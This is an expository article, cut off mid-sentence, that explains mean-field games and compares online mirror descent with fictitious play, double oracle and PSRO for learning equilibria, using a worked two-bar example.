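# Online mirror descent for learning equilibria in multi-agent and mean-field games, compared with best-response methods

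## Games, populations and what it means to learn an equilibrium

A game is any situation in which several decision-makers, called players, choose how to act and each player's reward depends on the others' choices. Firms setting prices, drivers picking routes and opponents at a poker table are all playing games. The most common solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a higher reward by changing only their own behaviour. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) presents a version with two arrested accomplices. Each would serve one year if both kept silent, but each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium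 both confess and serve three years.

Finding an equilibrium quickly becomes harder as the number of players grows. If each player can stand in any of ten places, five players have 100,000 joint positions and ten players have ten billion. Mean-field games avoid this growth by letting the number of players go to infinity and representing them all with one distribution. Researchers mostly compute the equilibria of these games by repeated adjustment, using two main kinds of method. Best-response methods, of which fictitious play is the oldest, compute in each round the best reply to what the others have done so far. Online mirror descent instead measures how good each action is under the current behaviour, adds the result to a running total for that action, and favours the actions with the highest totals.

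### Mean-field games

A mean-field game has infinitely many identical players, each affected by the others only through their distribution and too small to change it. Learning methods mostly work with games that have finitely many states, actions and time steps. At each time step n = 0, 1, …, T, a player is in a state x (such as a square on a grid, or "healthy" or "infected") and picks an action a. The last step, T, is called the horizon. The mean field μ lists the share μₙ(x) of the population in each state x at each step n. A player in state x who takes action a receives a reward r(x, a, μₙ) and moves to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a, μₙ).

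Both the reward and the transitions may depend on the crowd. In models of crowd motion, the reward is lower where many people stand. In the epidemic model that Guo and Laurière describe, the transitions depend on the crowd because a healthy person who goes out catches the disease with a probability proportional to the share of the population already infected.

A policy π gives the probability πₙ(a | x) of each action in each state at each time. If every player follows the same policy, the population evolves in a fully predictable way, because individual luck averages out over infinitely many people. The forward equation describes this evolution. Starting from a given distribution μ₀,

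μₙ₊₁(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a μₙ(x) · πₙ(a | x) · p(x′ | x, a, μₙ).

The share of people in state x′ at the next step is the sum, over all current states and actions, of the share who are in that state, take that action and move to x′. One pass from n = 0 to T gives the whole mean field, and μ^π denotes the mean field when everybody plays π.

Write J(π, μ) for the total reward that one player can expect from following π while the population behaves as μ. An equilibrium is then a pair, a policy π̂ and a mean field μ̂, that meets two conditions:

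- Optimality: J(π̂, μ̂) ≥ J(π, μ̂) for every policy π, so no player does better against this population by behaving differently.
- Consistency: μ̂ = μ^π̂, so the population is the one that the policy itself produces.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both at once is difficult because changing the policy changes the population, and the new population may require a different policy. At least one pair of policy and population satisfies both conditions whenever rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the mean field.

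Real populations are finite, so a mean-field game is of little use if its solutions fail when the number of players is finite. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under the same continuity condition an equilibrium policy of the mean-field game is nearly an equilibrium of the corresponding game with many players. For any ε > 0, if there are enough players, none of them can gain more than ε by switching to another policy that depends only on the time and the player's own state.

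### Two bars

As a small example of these definitions, suppose each member of a large crowd chooses between two bars, A and B, on the same evening. If a share m of the crowd goes to A, each visitor to A gets a payoff of 1.3 − m and each visitor to B gets m, which is 1 minus B's share of the crowd. The payoffs at both bars therefore fall at the same rate as they fill, and A's payoff is 0.3 higher when the two are equally full. Because there is a single decision and no later state, the mean field is just the number m, and a policy is just the probability of going to A. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, call such one-shot games static.

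A and B must have equal payoffs at equilibrium. If A's payoff were higher, everyone would go to A, so m would be 1. But then A's payoff would be 0.3 and B's would be 1, a contradiction. If B's payoff were higher, m would be 0, so A's payoff would be 1.3 and B's would be 0, which is also a contradiction. Setting 1.3 − m = m gives m = 0.65, and every visitor gets a payoff of 0.65.

At that point each player is indifferent, so any policy is a best reply, but only going to A with probability 0.65 reproduces the population m = 0.65. A rule that sends everyone to a single bar fails this consistency condition, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The same happens in a game that Cui and Koeppl use, in which people go left or right and are penalised for crowding on the side they choose. The only equilibrium there is to choose each side with probability 0.5. In the bar game, the average payoff, 2.3m − 2m²,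 peaks at about 0.661 when m = 0.575, so the equilibrium falls slightly short of what the crowd could achieve together.

The bar example also shows how quickly the infinite-crowd approximation improves as the number of patrons N grows. Each patron makes up 1/N of the crowd, so their visit slightly lowers the payoff of the bar they choose. When every patron goes to A with probability 0.65, one patron can gain at most 0.105/N by deviating, which is about 0.005 with 20 patrons and 0.0005 with 200.

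### Evaluating a policy and finding a best response

When the mean field is fixed at some μ, the game reduces to an ordinary decision problem for one player. The standard tool for such problems is the Q-function, the expected total reward from taking action a in state x at time n and then either following a given policy π (written Q^π,μ) or acting optimally from then on (written Q^∗,μ).

Both functions come from a recursion that runs backwards in time. At the last step no future remains, and each of them equals the immediate reward r(x, a, μ_T). At every earlier step,

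Qₙ^π,μ(x, a) = r(x, a, μₙ) + Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a, μₙ) · Σ_b πₙ₊₁(b | x′) · Qₙ₊₁^π,μ(x′, b)

Qₙ^∗,μ(x, a) = r(x, a, μₙ) + Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a, μₙ) · max_b Qₙ₊₁^∗,μ(x′, b)

The two lines differ only in that the upper one takes the expectation over the next action b under the policy π, while the lower one takes the maximum over b. Computing Q^π,μ is policy evaluation and leaves the policy unchanged. Computing Q^∗,μ yields a best response, a policy with the highest possible return against μ, which chooses an action with the highest value of Q^∗,μ in every state. If several actions tie for the highest value, there are many best responses.

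Suppose players walk into town before choosing a bar, the walk gives no reward, and half the crowd is in each bar. The reward is then 0.8 at A and 0.5 at B. For a player who will choose by tossing a coin, the walk has value ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.65 under Q^π,μ. Its value under Q^∗,μ is 0.8, because the optimal continuation always goes to A. Without the walk there is no next action, so the two Q-functions coincide, and both give A the value 1.3 − m and B the value m. Learning methods in the original two-bar game can therefore differ only in how they use these two values and in which m they use to compute them.

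### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

Exploitability is the amount that one player could gain by switching to a best response while everybody else keeps to the policy:

E(π) = max_π′ J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π).

The population stays at μ^π in both terms, since one player among infinitely many cannot change it. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy.

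With the crowd split evenly between the bars, the average visitor earns 0.65 and a player who goes straight to A earns 0.8, so the exploitability at m = 0.5 is 0.15. Exploitability equals (1 − m)(1.3 − 2m) below the equilibrium and m(2m − 1.3) above it. It falls to 0.04 at m = 0.6 and to zero at the equilibrium, m = 0.65, then rises to 0.07 at m = 0.7 and 0.7 when everyone is at A. The maximum in the definition is a best-response problem, so measuring exploitability requires computing a best response even if the learning algorithm never does.

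### What "learning" means here

Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "learning". In economics, players learn by adjusting their behaviour over time, and may eventually reach an equilibrium. In machine learning, a program learns if its performance improves with data. Work on mean-field games uses both meanings. A method updates a policy and a population in each round k = 0, 1, 2, …. The updates can use exact formulas if the rewards and transition probabilities are available, or sampled experience if they are not. These rounds are separate from the time steps of the game, and each round revises the policy for all time steps from 0 to T.

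Success can also mean either that the policy in use approaches equilibrium, which is last-iterate convergence, or that only the average over all rounds does. If the whole crowd goes to A on 13 evenings out of 20 and to B on the other seven, the average share at A is exactly the equilibrium value of 0.65, but the exploitability is 0.7 or 1.3 every evening. When only the average converges, someone who wants a policy to deploy has to recover it from the average.

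The ideas came from separate fields. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 for solving two-player games, and Julia Robinson analysed it the same year. Mirror descent comes from convex optimisation, the theory of minimising bowl-shaped functions. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin's work of 1979. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced mean-field games in 2006 and 2007, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently developed the same idea at about the same time. Both groups worked in continuous time, where the forward and backward equations are differential equations.

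### Monotone and contractive games

No method can be expected to work on every game. *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Yardim and colleagues that solving mean-field games in general is PPAD-complete, and complexity theorists conjecture that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm. Proofs of convergence therefore assume something about the game, and two assumptions are the most common.

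A game is monotone if crowding lowers reward, so that players gain nothing on balance by moving as the crowd moves. The condition goes back to Lasry and Lions. It applies to games whose transition probabilities do not depend on the crowd. Let ρ and ρ′ be any two distributions of the population over state-action pairs, and μ and μ′ the corresponding distributions over states. The game is monotone if, at every time step,

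Σ_x,a (ρ(x, a) − ρ′(x, a)) · (r(x, a, μ) − r(x, a, μ′)) ≤ 0,

and strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever ρ and ρ′ differ. In games where the reward depends on the crowd's actions as well, as it does at the bars, ρ takes the place of μ inside r. For two crowds with shares m and m′ at A, the sum comes to −2(m − m′)², so the two-bar game is strictly monotone.

Strict monotonicity leaves room for only one equilibrium population, and the argument is short. Summed over the whole game, the condition implies that for two policies π and π′ with different populations,

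J(π, μ^π) + J(π′, μ^π′) − J(π, μ^π′) − J(π′, μ^π) < 0.

If both policies were equilibria, π would earn at least as much as π′ against μ^π, and π′ at least as much as π against μ^π′. The left-hand side would then be zero or more, which is a contradiction.

Contractive games rest on a different idea. Take a population μ, find the best response to it, and let Γ(μ) be the population that results when everybody adopts that response. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, a suite of test problems, call a game contractive if the best response is always unique and there is a constant κ < 1 such that

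‖Γ(μ) − Γ(μ′)‖ ≤ κ · ‖μ − μ′‖

for all populations μ and μ′, where the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. Each round of best response then brings any two populations closer by at least the factor κ. A classical theorem of Stefan Banach guarantees that there is exactly one equilibrium and that plain repetition of Γ finds it.

This is a strong requirement, and the two-bar game does not meet it. The best response is to go to A if 64% of the crowd is there, but to go to B if 66% is, so a change of two percentage points switches the response completely. This failure is the normal case. Cui and Koeppl proved that if the rule for choosing a best response picks from finitely many policies, as any rule that selects a single top action does, then Γ is either constant or not a contraction. In Magnino and colleagues' own contractive example, Γ is constant because moving is penalized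 so heavily that staying put is the best response to every crowd.

Smoothing the best response into a softmax can restore the contraction. A softmax gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. In the bar example, the softmax response changes by at most 1/(2τ) for each unit of change in m, so it is a contraction for every τ above ½. With τ = 1, however, repeatedly applying it leads to m ≈ 0.55, where the exploitability is still 0.09. Zeng and colleagues object that much of the theory that relies on contraction usually needs such heavy smoothing that the solution reveals little about the original game.

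Neither class contains the other. The bar game is monotone but not contractive. If the reward were 2 + m at A and 0 at B, crowding would raise the reward at A, so the game would not be monotone. Going to A would still be the best reply to every crowd, so Γ would be constant and therefore contractive. Monotonicity depends on the direction in which the crowd affects rewards, while contraction depends on how strongly the best reply reacts to the crowd.

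Many games of interest belong to neither class because people like to be where others are. If the reward is m at A and 1 − m at B, each visitor receives the share of the crowd at their bar. The game then has three equilibria, all with zero exploitability: everyone at A, everyone at B, and an even split, in which visitors receive only half as much. In a similar game with two beach bars and a reward for being near others, Magnino and colleagues found that online mirror descent settled on the left-hand bar, while a method that searches directly for policies of low exploitability settled on the right-hand one.

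## The case for computing best responses

Best-response methods alternate between finding the best reply to a fixed population and combining that reply with the earlier ones. The first step is a single-player decision problem, which any strong solver for such problems can solve. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, demonstrated this by running the same procedure with two solvers: backward induction, which computes Q^∗,μ exactly by recursion, and Q-learning, which estimates it from sampled moves and rewards. In a game with 100 positions and 30 time steps, exploitability fell at a rate close to one over the number of rounds with backward induction, and more slowly with Q-learning. They expected solvers built on neural networks to extend the method to far larger games.

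Computing a best response also helps measure progress, because only a policy evaluation is then needed to compute exploitability. Perrin and colleagues recommend tracking exploitability throughout learning and comparing it with its starting value, since its size depends on the scale of the rewards. An imperfect best-response solver underestimates exploitability, because its reply earns less than the true best response.

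Proponents also point out that averaging best responses is provably stable in monotone games. The simplest best-response method, which does no averaging, shows why averaging is necessary.

### Fixed-point iteration

Fixed-point iteration repeatedly applies the map Γ from the definition of contractive games. Each step computes a best response to the current mean field and runs the forward equation under that policy to get the next mean field. This always converges to the equilibrium in contractive games, but it fails to converge in the two-bar game. If half the crowd starts at A, the payoff is 0.8 at A and 0.5 at B, so everyone goes to A. The payoffs become 0.3 at A and 1 at B, so everyone goes to B. The payoff at A is then 1.3, and the whole crowd returns to A. The share at A keeps alternating between 1 and 0, and exploitability alternates between 0.7 and 1.3, far above its starting value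 of 0.15.

Even if the population started at the equilibrium, a rule that picks a single best action would send everyone to the same bar. Guo and Laurière observed similar oscillations in a simulated crowd moving through a concert room.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, players respond to the average of all past populations instead of the latest one. If π^k is a best response to the average μ̄^(k−1), the next average is

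μ̄^k = k/(k+1) · μ̄^(k−1) + 1/(k+1) · μ^(π^k).

The starting population counts as the first entry, so the newest reply gets the same weight as every earlier entry. The two-bar game, started again from an even split, goes as follows.

| Round | Average share at A | Payoff at A | Payoff at B | Exploitability of the average | Best reply | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | A | 0.75 |
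| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 | B | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | A | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.019 | A | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.07 | B | 0.583 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.717 | 0.583 | 0.056 | A | 0.643 |

The replies still jump between the bars, and only the average converges. Each jump moves the average less than the one before. For large k, exploitability after k rounds is at most about 0.46/k. It does not fall steadily, because the average overshoots 0.65 in both directions.

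In a game with several time steps, the method must also find a policy that produces the average population. Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives the wrong answer. Suppose one reply brings 90% of the crowd to a certain square and sends them all left, and another brings 10% there and sends them all right. On average, half the crowd reaches the square, and 45% of the whole crowd goes left. A plain average of the two policies would send only 25% of the crowd left. The correct average weights each reply by how often it visits the state. If μⁱ is the population that reply πⁱ produces, then

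π̄ₙ(a | x) = Σ_i μₙⁱ(x) · πₙⁱ(a | x) / Σ_i μₙⁱ(x),

which sends 90% of the people on the square to the left, as it should. In states that no reply visits, any choice will do.

Perrin and colleagues prove that this policy reproduces the average population exactly. Each μⁱ obeys the forward equation for πⁱ, and averaging these equations over i gives the forward equation for π̄. This works because the formula makes the average of μₙⁱ(x) · πₙⁱ(a | x) equal to μ̄ₙ(x) · π̄ₙ(a | x). The argument assumes that every reply faces the same transition probabilities. If the transitions depend on the crowd, as in an epidemic, the recovered policy may produce a different population. Guo and Laurière therefore treat the average population as the main output of fictitious play, and the policy as useful mainly near equilibrium. When neural networks represent the policies, the ratio is hard to compute, so neural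 versions of fictitious play have to approximate it.

### The 1/t guarantee

The main theorem of Perrin and colleagues concerns an idealised version of fictitious play in which the rounds merge into continuous learning time t. From t = 1 onwards, the average population moves steadily towards the best response:

dμ̄/dt = (1/t) · (μ^BR − μ̄),

where μ^BR is the population that a best response to μ̄ produces. The theorem covers monotone games whose reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and action and a part that depends on the state and the crowd. In such games the exploitability φ of the average policy satisfies

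dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t.

It follows that t · φ never increases, so φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t.

The proof differentiates the exploitability φ directly. Let ρ^BR and ρ̄ be the distributions over state-action pairs under the best response and the average policy. Then φ is the sum of (ρ^BR − ρ̄) · r(μ̄) over all time steps, states and actions, where ρ^BR, ρ̄ and r(μ̄) all change as t grows.

- The best response itself changes. This has no first-order effect on φ, because the reply is already optimal.
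- The average ρ̄ moves towards ρ^BR at the rate (ρ^BR − ρ̄)/t. This contributes exactly −φ/t.
- The rewards change because the crowd moves. This contributes the sum of (ρ^BR − ρ̄) · dr/dt, which equals t times the sum of dρ̄/dt · dr/dt.

We need monotonicity only for the last term, the sum of dρ̄/dt · dr/dt. If we apply the monotonicity condition to the average populations at two nearby times and let the times approach each other, we find that this sum is at most zero. Dropping it therefore leaves the inequality.

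In the two-bar game, this last term accounts for most of the fall in exploitability. At m = 0.7, where φ = 0.07, the movement of the average contributes −0.07/t and the change in rewards contributes −0.98/t, so exploitability falls 15 times as fast as the theorem guarantees. If people prefer company, the term changes sign. With a reward of m at A and 1 − m at B, a crowd that starts with 60% at A drifts towards A. Its exploitability rises from 0.08 to 0.125 at m = 0.75, then falls to zero when everyone is at A. Fictitious play still finds an equilibrium in this case, but exploitability is no longer guaranteed to fall steadily.

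Perrin and colleagues extend the theorem to games with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, and to games with common noise, meaning random events that affect all players at once, such as a bar closing early. With common noise, policies depend on the events so far, and the same inequality holds. Perolat and colleagues extend the theorem to several populations that affect one another, such as predators and prey. There φ is the sum of the populations' exploitabilities, and the monotonicity condition also sums over the populations. They also use the result to prove that every such monotone game has an equilibrium.

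### Potential games

A different explanation of why fictitious play works applies to potential games, in which all the rewards are the partial derivatives of a single function F of the population. The two-bar game is one. Its potential is

F(m) = 1.3m − m²/2 + (1 − m) − (1 − m)²/2,

and the slope of F, 1.3 − 2m, is the difference between the payoffs at A and B. F peaks where the payoffs are equal, at the equilibrium m = 0.65. It differs from the crowd's average payoff, which peaks at 0.575.

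Fictitious play in such a game is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for maximising a concave function over a convex set. At each step, Frank-Wolfe finds the feasible point that maximises the function's linear approximation at the current point, and moves part of the way there. For a potential game, the coefficients of this approximation are the rewards at the current population, so the point that maximises it is a best response. Moving a fraction 1/(k+1) of the way there is fictitious play's averaging step. When F is concave, exploitability is an upper bound on how far F is below its maximum.

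In games with continuous movement, players usually incur a movement cost that depends on their speed. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) establishes the same equivalence for these games, provided that the algorithm linearises only the crowding part of F and keeps the movement cost exact. If the algorithm also linearised the movement cost, its subproblem would no longer be the one a player faces.

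Meynard (2026), in *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, extends fictitious play to potential games in which players react to each other's controls as well as their positions. A control here is a player's velocity over time. Each round computes the joint distribution of positions and controls under the current average control, finds the best reply α^n to it, and sets

ᾱ^(n+1) = (1 − η_n) · ᾱ^n + η_n · α^n,

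where the weights η_n do not increase over time. This averages the controls themselves, whereas the earlier method averages populations. That makes sense for velocities, because the average of a step left and a step right is standing still, but there is no average of "go to A" and "go to B". Meynard proves convergence to the set of equilibria without monotonicity and with common noise, but gives no rate. The proof requires costs that are convex in a player's own position and control, and Meynard tried without success to remove the condition on position in general.

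Researchers have also adapted fictitious play to other kinds of games. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) studies games in which each player chooses only when to quit. It adds a reward for randomness and proves that two versions of fictitious play converge, one of them under the Lasry-Lions monotonicity condition. *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs* (2026) uses the method for games with finitely many players in continuous time. Fixing the opponents' strategies in each round turns one large coupled system of equations into a separate control problem for each player.

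### How averaging slows learning

The usual objection to fictitious play is that its averaging weight shrinks. After 1,000 rounds, a new best response moves the average only about a thousandth of the way toward itself, however wrong the average is. For example, suppose each member of a crowd plays rock-paper-scissors against a random other member, and everyone starts with rock. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, describes the resulting pattern: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is longer than the last because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. Exploitability is 2/9, or 0.22, after nine rounds and 0.022 after 900, so a hundredfold increase in rounds reduces it only tenfold.

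This is a rate of t^(−1/2), and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always achieves it in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Perrin and colleagues made the corresponding conjecture for monotone mean-field games in discrete time. Wang refuted Karlin's conjecture with a ten-action game in which the rate is t^(−1/3) and no two replies tie for best after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions and a rate of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. They checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds in the 20-action game and 256 times as many in the 76-action game.

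Abernethy and colleagues state their result for two players, but it also implies that the conjectured t^(−1/2) rate fails in some monotone mean-field games. In their games, one action's gain against another equals the other's loss. Suppose each member of a crowd chooses a location and receives its average payoff against the locations the others chose. The monotonicity sum is then zero for any two crowds, so the game is monotone, though not strictly. Fictitious play produces the same sequence of replies as in the two-player game, and its exploitability is half the two-player error, so it converges at the same rate.

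The continuous-time theorem still holds, because the slowdown comes from taking discrete steps. In the two-bar game, the continuous process starts at m = 0.5, reaches 0.65 at t ≈ 1.43 and can stay there, while the discrete version overshoots 0.65 in both directions. The 1/t rate also comes from the chosen weight. If the average moves towards the best response at a constant rate α instead of 1/t, the same proof gives dφ/dt ≤ −αφ, so exploitability falls exponentially.

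This suggests keeping the weight constant in discrete time too, which Guo and Laurière call damped fixed-point iteration:

μ̄^(k+1) = (1 − α) · μ̄^k + α · μ^(π^(k+1)).

With α = 1 it is plain fixed-point iteration. A smaller α makes the swings smaller, but with exact best responses they never die out. In the two-bar game with α = 0.1, the share at A can keep moving between 0.585 and 0.685, with exploitability up to 0.054. With α = 0.01 the range narrows to between 0.6435 and 0.6535 and exploitability stays below 0.005, but a crowd that starts at B needs 105 rounds to reach that range. Fictitious play reaches similar accuracy after about 100 rounds and then keeps improving.

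A constant weight works better when a softmax replaces the exact best response, so that a small change in the crowd no longer reverses the reply. Guo and Laurière give a general condition. Let Φ(μ) be the population that follows from the smoothed reply to μ, and let G(μ) = μ − Φ(μ), which is zero at a fixed point. Suppose there are constants c > 0 and M such that, for all μ and μ′,

⟨G(μ) − G(μ′), μ − μ′⟩ ≥ c · ‖μ − μ′‖² and ‖G(μ) − G(μ′)‖ ≤ M · ‖μ − μ′‖,

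where the angle brackets denote the inner product and the bars the Euclidean norm. Any α up to 1 that is also below 2c/M² then makes the damped update a contraction, which converges geometrically.

In the two-bar game, their analysis of congestion guarantees convergence at temperature τ when the weight α is below 2/(1 + 1/(2τ)). With τ = 0.1 this limit is one third, and a weight of 0.25 reduces the distance to the fixed point by at least a quarter in every round. Undamped iteration has a convergence guarantee only for τ above ½. At τ = 0.1 the damped iteration settles at m ≈ 0.625, where exploitability is 0.019. Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces the final exploitability to 0.002 but also lowers the limit on α to 0.039, which slows convergence, so α and τ must be tuned together.

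It is more limited in games where people like company. With a reward of m at A and 1 − m at B, and any τ below ½, Guo and Laurière show that no positive weight makes the update a contraction near the even split. A crowd that starts slightly away from the even split moves further from it and gathers mostly at one bar. In their concert-room runs with exact best responses and α = 0.01, progress was slow at first, and the iteration began to oscillate when the players' movements weren't random.

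Other remedies change the weight on each new reply or the reply itself. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) summarises proofs that a weight of p/(k+p) in round k gives an error of order k^(−p), first for potential games and later for more general ones. The best p depends on how convex the movement cost is. Larger weights cannot help at the two bars, where the reply jumps from one extreme to the other, because they increase the overshoot. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player responds to the history and to the action the opponent would play next.

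### Growing a set of replies

Fictitious play gives every past reply the same weight. The double oracle method, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. It keeps a set of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game in which players may use only the policies in their sets.
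2. For each player, compute a best response to that equilibrium among all policies.
3. Add the new responses to the sets. If neither set grows, stop.

When double oracle stops, no player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium of the restricted game, so it is also an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' action sets might start with only rock. The best response is paper, and the restricted game with rock and paper has the equilibrium "always paper". The best response to that is scissors, and the game with all three actions has the exact equilibrium of one third each. Fictitious play only approaches this mixture gradually. But double oracle makes no visible progress before the last step, because "always rock" and "always paper" are equally exploitable.

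The method must stop eventually, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round adds at least one. But a game with ten states, two actions and ten time steps has 2^100 deterministic policies, so the method is useful only when a small set of them is enough.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised double oracle in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO trains each new reply with reinforcement learning, fills in a payoff table from simulated matches between the policies, and uses a separate rule to set the weight on each policy in the set. Different rules recover the other methods in this section. Putting all the weight on the latest reply gives repeated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and the weights from an equilibrium of the table give double oracle.

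*Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller et al., 2021) adapts PSRO to mean-field games. The main obstacle is the payoff table. A table is enough in a two-player game because the payoff against a mixture of two policies is the average of the payoffs against each. This can fail in a mean-field game. Perrin and colleagues, for example, use a game whose reward includes −log μ(x) to discourage crowding. If one policy puts 10% of the crowd at a location and another puts 40% there, the average of the two terms is 1.61, but an equal mixture puts 25% there, which gives 1.39. The restricted game is therefore generally nonlinear, and Guo and Laurière note that it needs its own optimisation or regret-minimisation methods.

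Mean-field PSRO does not need monotonicity. Muller and colleagues prove that it converges to Nash equilibria in a wide range of games without structural assumptions, although each round then includes an equilibrium problem that can itself be hard. They also prove convergence to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a policy to each player and nobody gains by deviating from it, and to coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. The coarse condition is easier to satisfy. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) reports that, in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the coarse version of mean-field PSRO recommended three almost pure strategies. The correlated version had to recommend strategies closer to optimal play, since players who know their recommendation can exploit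 a poor one. In the same small games, regret matching found equilibria much faster than PSRO. Regret matching adds up how much better each action would have done in past rounds and plays actions in proportion to those totals, without computing best responses.

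## The case for evaluating the current policy and adding up its values

Online mirror descent, like regret matching, keeps running totals and never solves for a best response. In each round it needs only the value of each action if everyone kept following the current policy.

*Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (Hadikhanloo, 2017) brought online mirror descent to mean-field games. In the games it studies, each player chooses a whole path through space, and the path's cost depends on speed and crowding. Under fictitious play, every player has to find the lowest-cost path against the average crowd in each round. Mirror descent needs only the slope of the cost at the path the player is already taking. Each player keeps a running total of these slopes, with weight 1/n in round n, and a fixed rule converts the total back into a path. Hadikhanloo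 proved that both procedures converge in monotone games under some further conditions.

Perolat and colleagues extended the idea to games with finitely many states and many time steps, and criticized fictitious play more bluntly. They argued that best responses remain hard to compute in large games, even with reinforcement learning, and that fictitious play makes slow progress in practice. It also has to store the latest best response, the average policy and a population for each, about twice what mirror descent stores.

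### The update

The method keeps one number y for each time step, state and action, the cumulative Q-function. All of them start at zero, which makes the first policy uniform. Round k then has four steps:

1. Run the forward equation under the current policy π^k to get the population μ^k.
2. Run the backward recursion for policy evaluation to get Q^k, the Q-function of π^k against μ^k.
3. Add it to the total: y^(k+1) = y^k + α · Q^k.
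4. In every state, play π^(k+1) = Γ(y^(k+1)), where Γ turns a list of totals into probabilities.

Γ is the softmax in nearly all applications. Guo and Laurière divide the total by a temperature τ, but only the ratio α/τ affects the policy, so τ can be set to 1.

In the two-bar game, the Q-values are the payoffs, 1.3 − m at A and m at B. Starting from an even split with α = 1, the method proceeds as follows.

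| Updates so far | Total for A | Total for B | Share at A | Payoff at A | Payoff at B | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.726 | 0.574 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 1.526 | 1.074 | 0.611 | 0.689 | 0.611 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 2.215 | 1.685 | 0.629 | 0.671 | 0.629 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2.885 | 2.315 | 0.639 | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.008 |

The share rises steadily towards 0.65 and exploitability roughly halves in each round. Fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.07 after its fourth best reply. With mirror descent, the current policy itself also converges, so there is no need to recover an average at the end.

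The share at A depends only on the difference between the two totals, A's lead L, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−L)). A share of 0.65 corresponds to a lead of ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.619. The lead stops changing only when both bars give the same payoff, which is the equilibrium condition. Similarly, in games with many steps, if an update leaves the policy unchanged, all actions in each state must have the same Q-value, because the softmax gives every action some probability. No player can then gain by choosing differently in any state, so the policy is an equilibrium. If an equilibrium never uses some action, the method can approach it but never reach it, as that action's total falls further and further behind.

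### Where the softmax comes from

Choosing the action with the highest total amounts to maximising ⟨y, p⟩, the sum of y(a) · p(a), over all probability vectors p. The solution of this problem jumps when the lead changes sign. Mirror descent makes it smooth by subtracting a strictly convex function h, the regulariser:

h*(y) = max_p [⟨y, p⟩ − h(p)].

The function h* is the convex conjugate of h, and Γ(y) is the vector p at which the maximum occurs. If y(a) rises by a small amount ε, the bracket rises by ε · p(a) at the old maximiser. The maximiser also shifts, but near a maximum this changes the value only to second order. The derivative of h* with respect to y(a) is therefore p(a), so Γ is the gradient of h*.

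For the softmax, take h to be the negative entropy, Σ_a p(a) · log p(a). The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative of the bracket has the same value λ for every action:

y(a) − log p(a) − 1 = λ.

So p(a) is proportional to exp(y(a)). Substituting this into the bracket gives h*(y) = log Σ_a exp(y(a)), whose derivative with respect to y(a) is again the softmax probability p(a).

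If the regulariser is instead half the sum of squared probabilities, Γ picks the probability vector closest to y. At the two bars, the share at A would then be ½ + L/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so B would have no visitors once A's lead L reached 1. Perolat and colleagues exclude this regulariser by requiring the slope of h to become infinite as any probability approaches zero. Entropy meets this requirement, so every action keeps a positive probability.

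### A cautious step from the previous policy

The update can also be written without any total. Because exp(y^k + αQ^k) is the product of exp(y^k) and exp(αQ^k), the new policy in any state is the old one with each probability rescaled:

π^(k+1)(a) = π^k(a) · exp(αQ^k(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π^k(b) · exp(αQ^k(b)).

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, use this to show that π^(k+1) solves a different problem, namely to maximise

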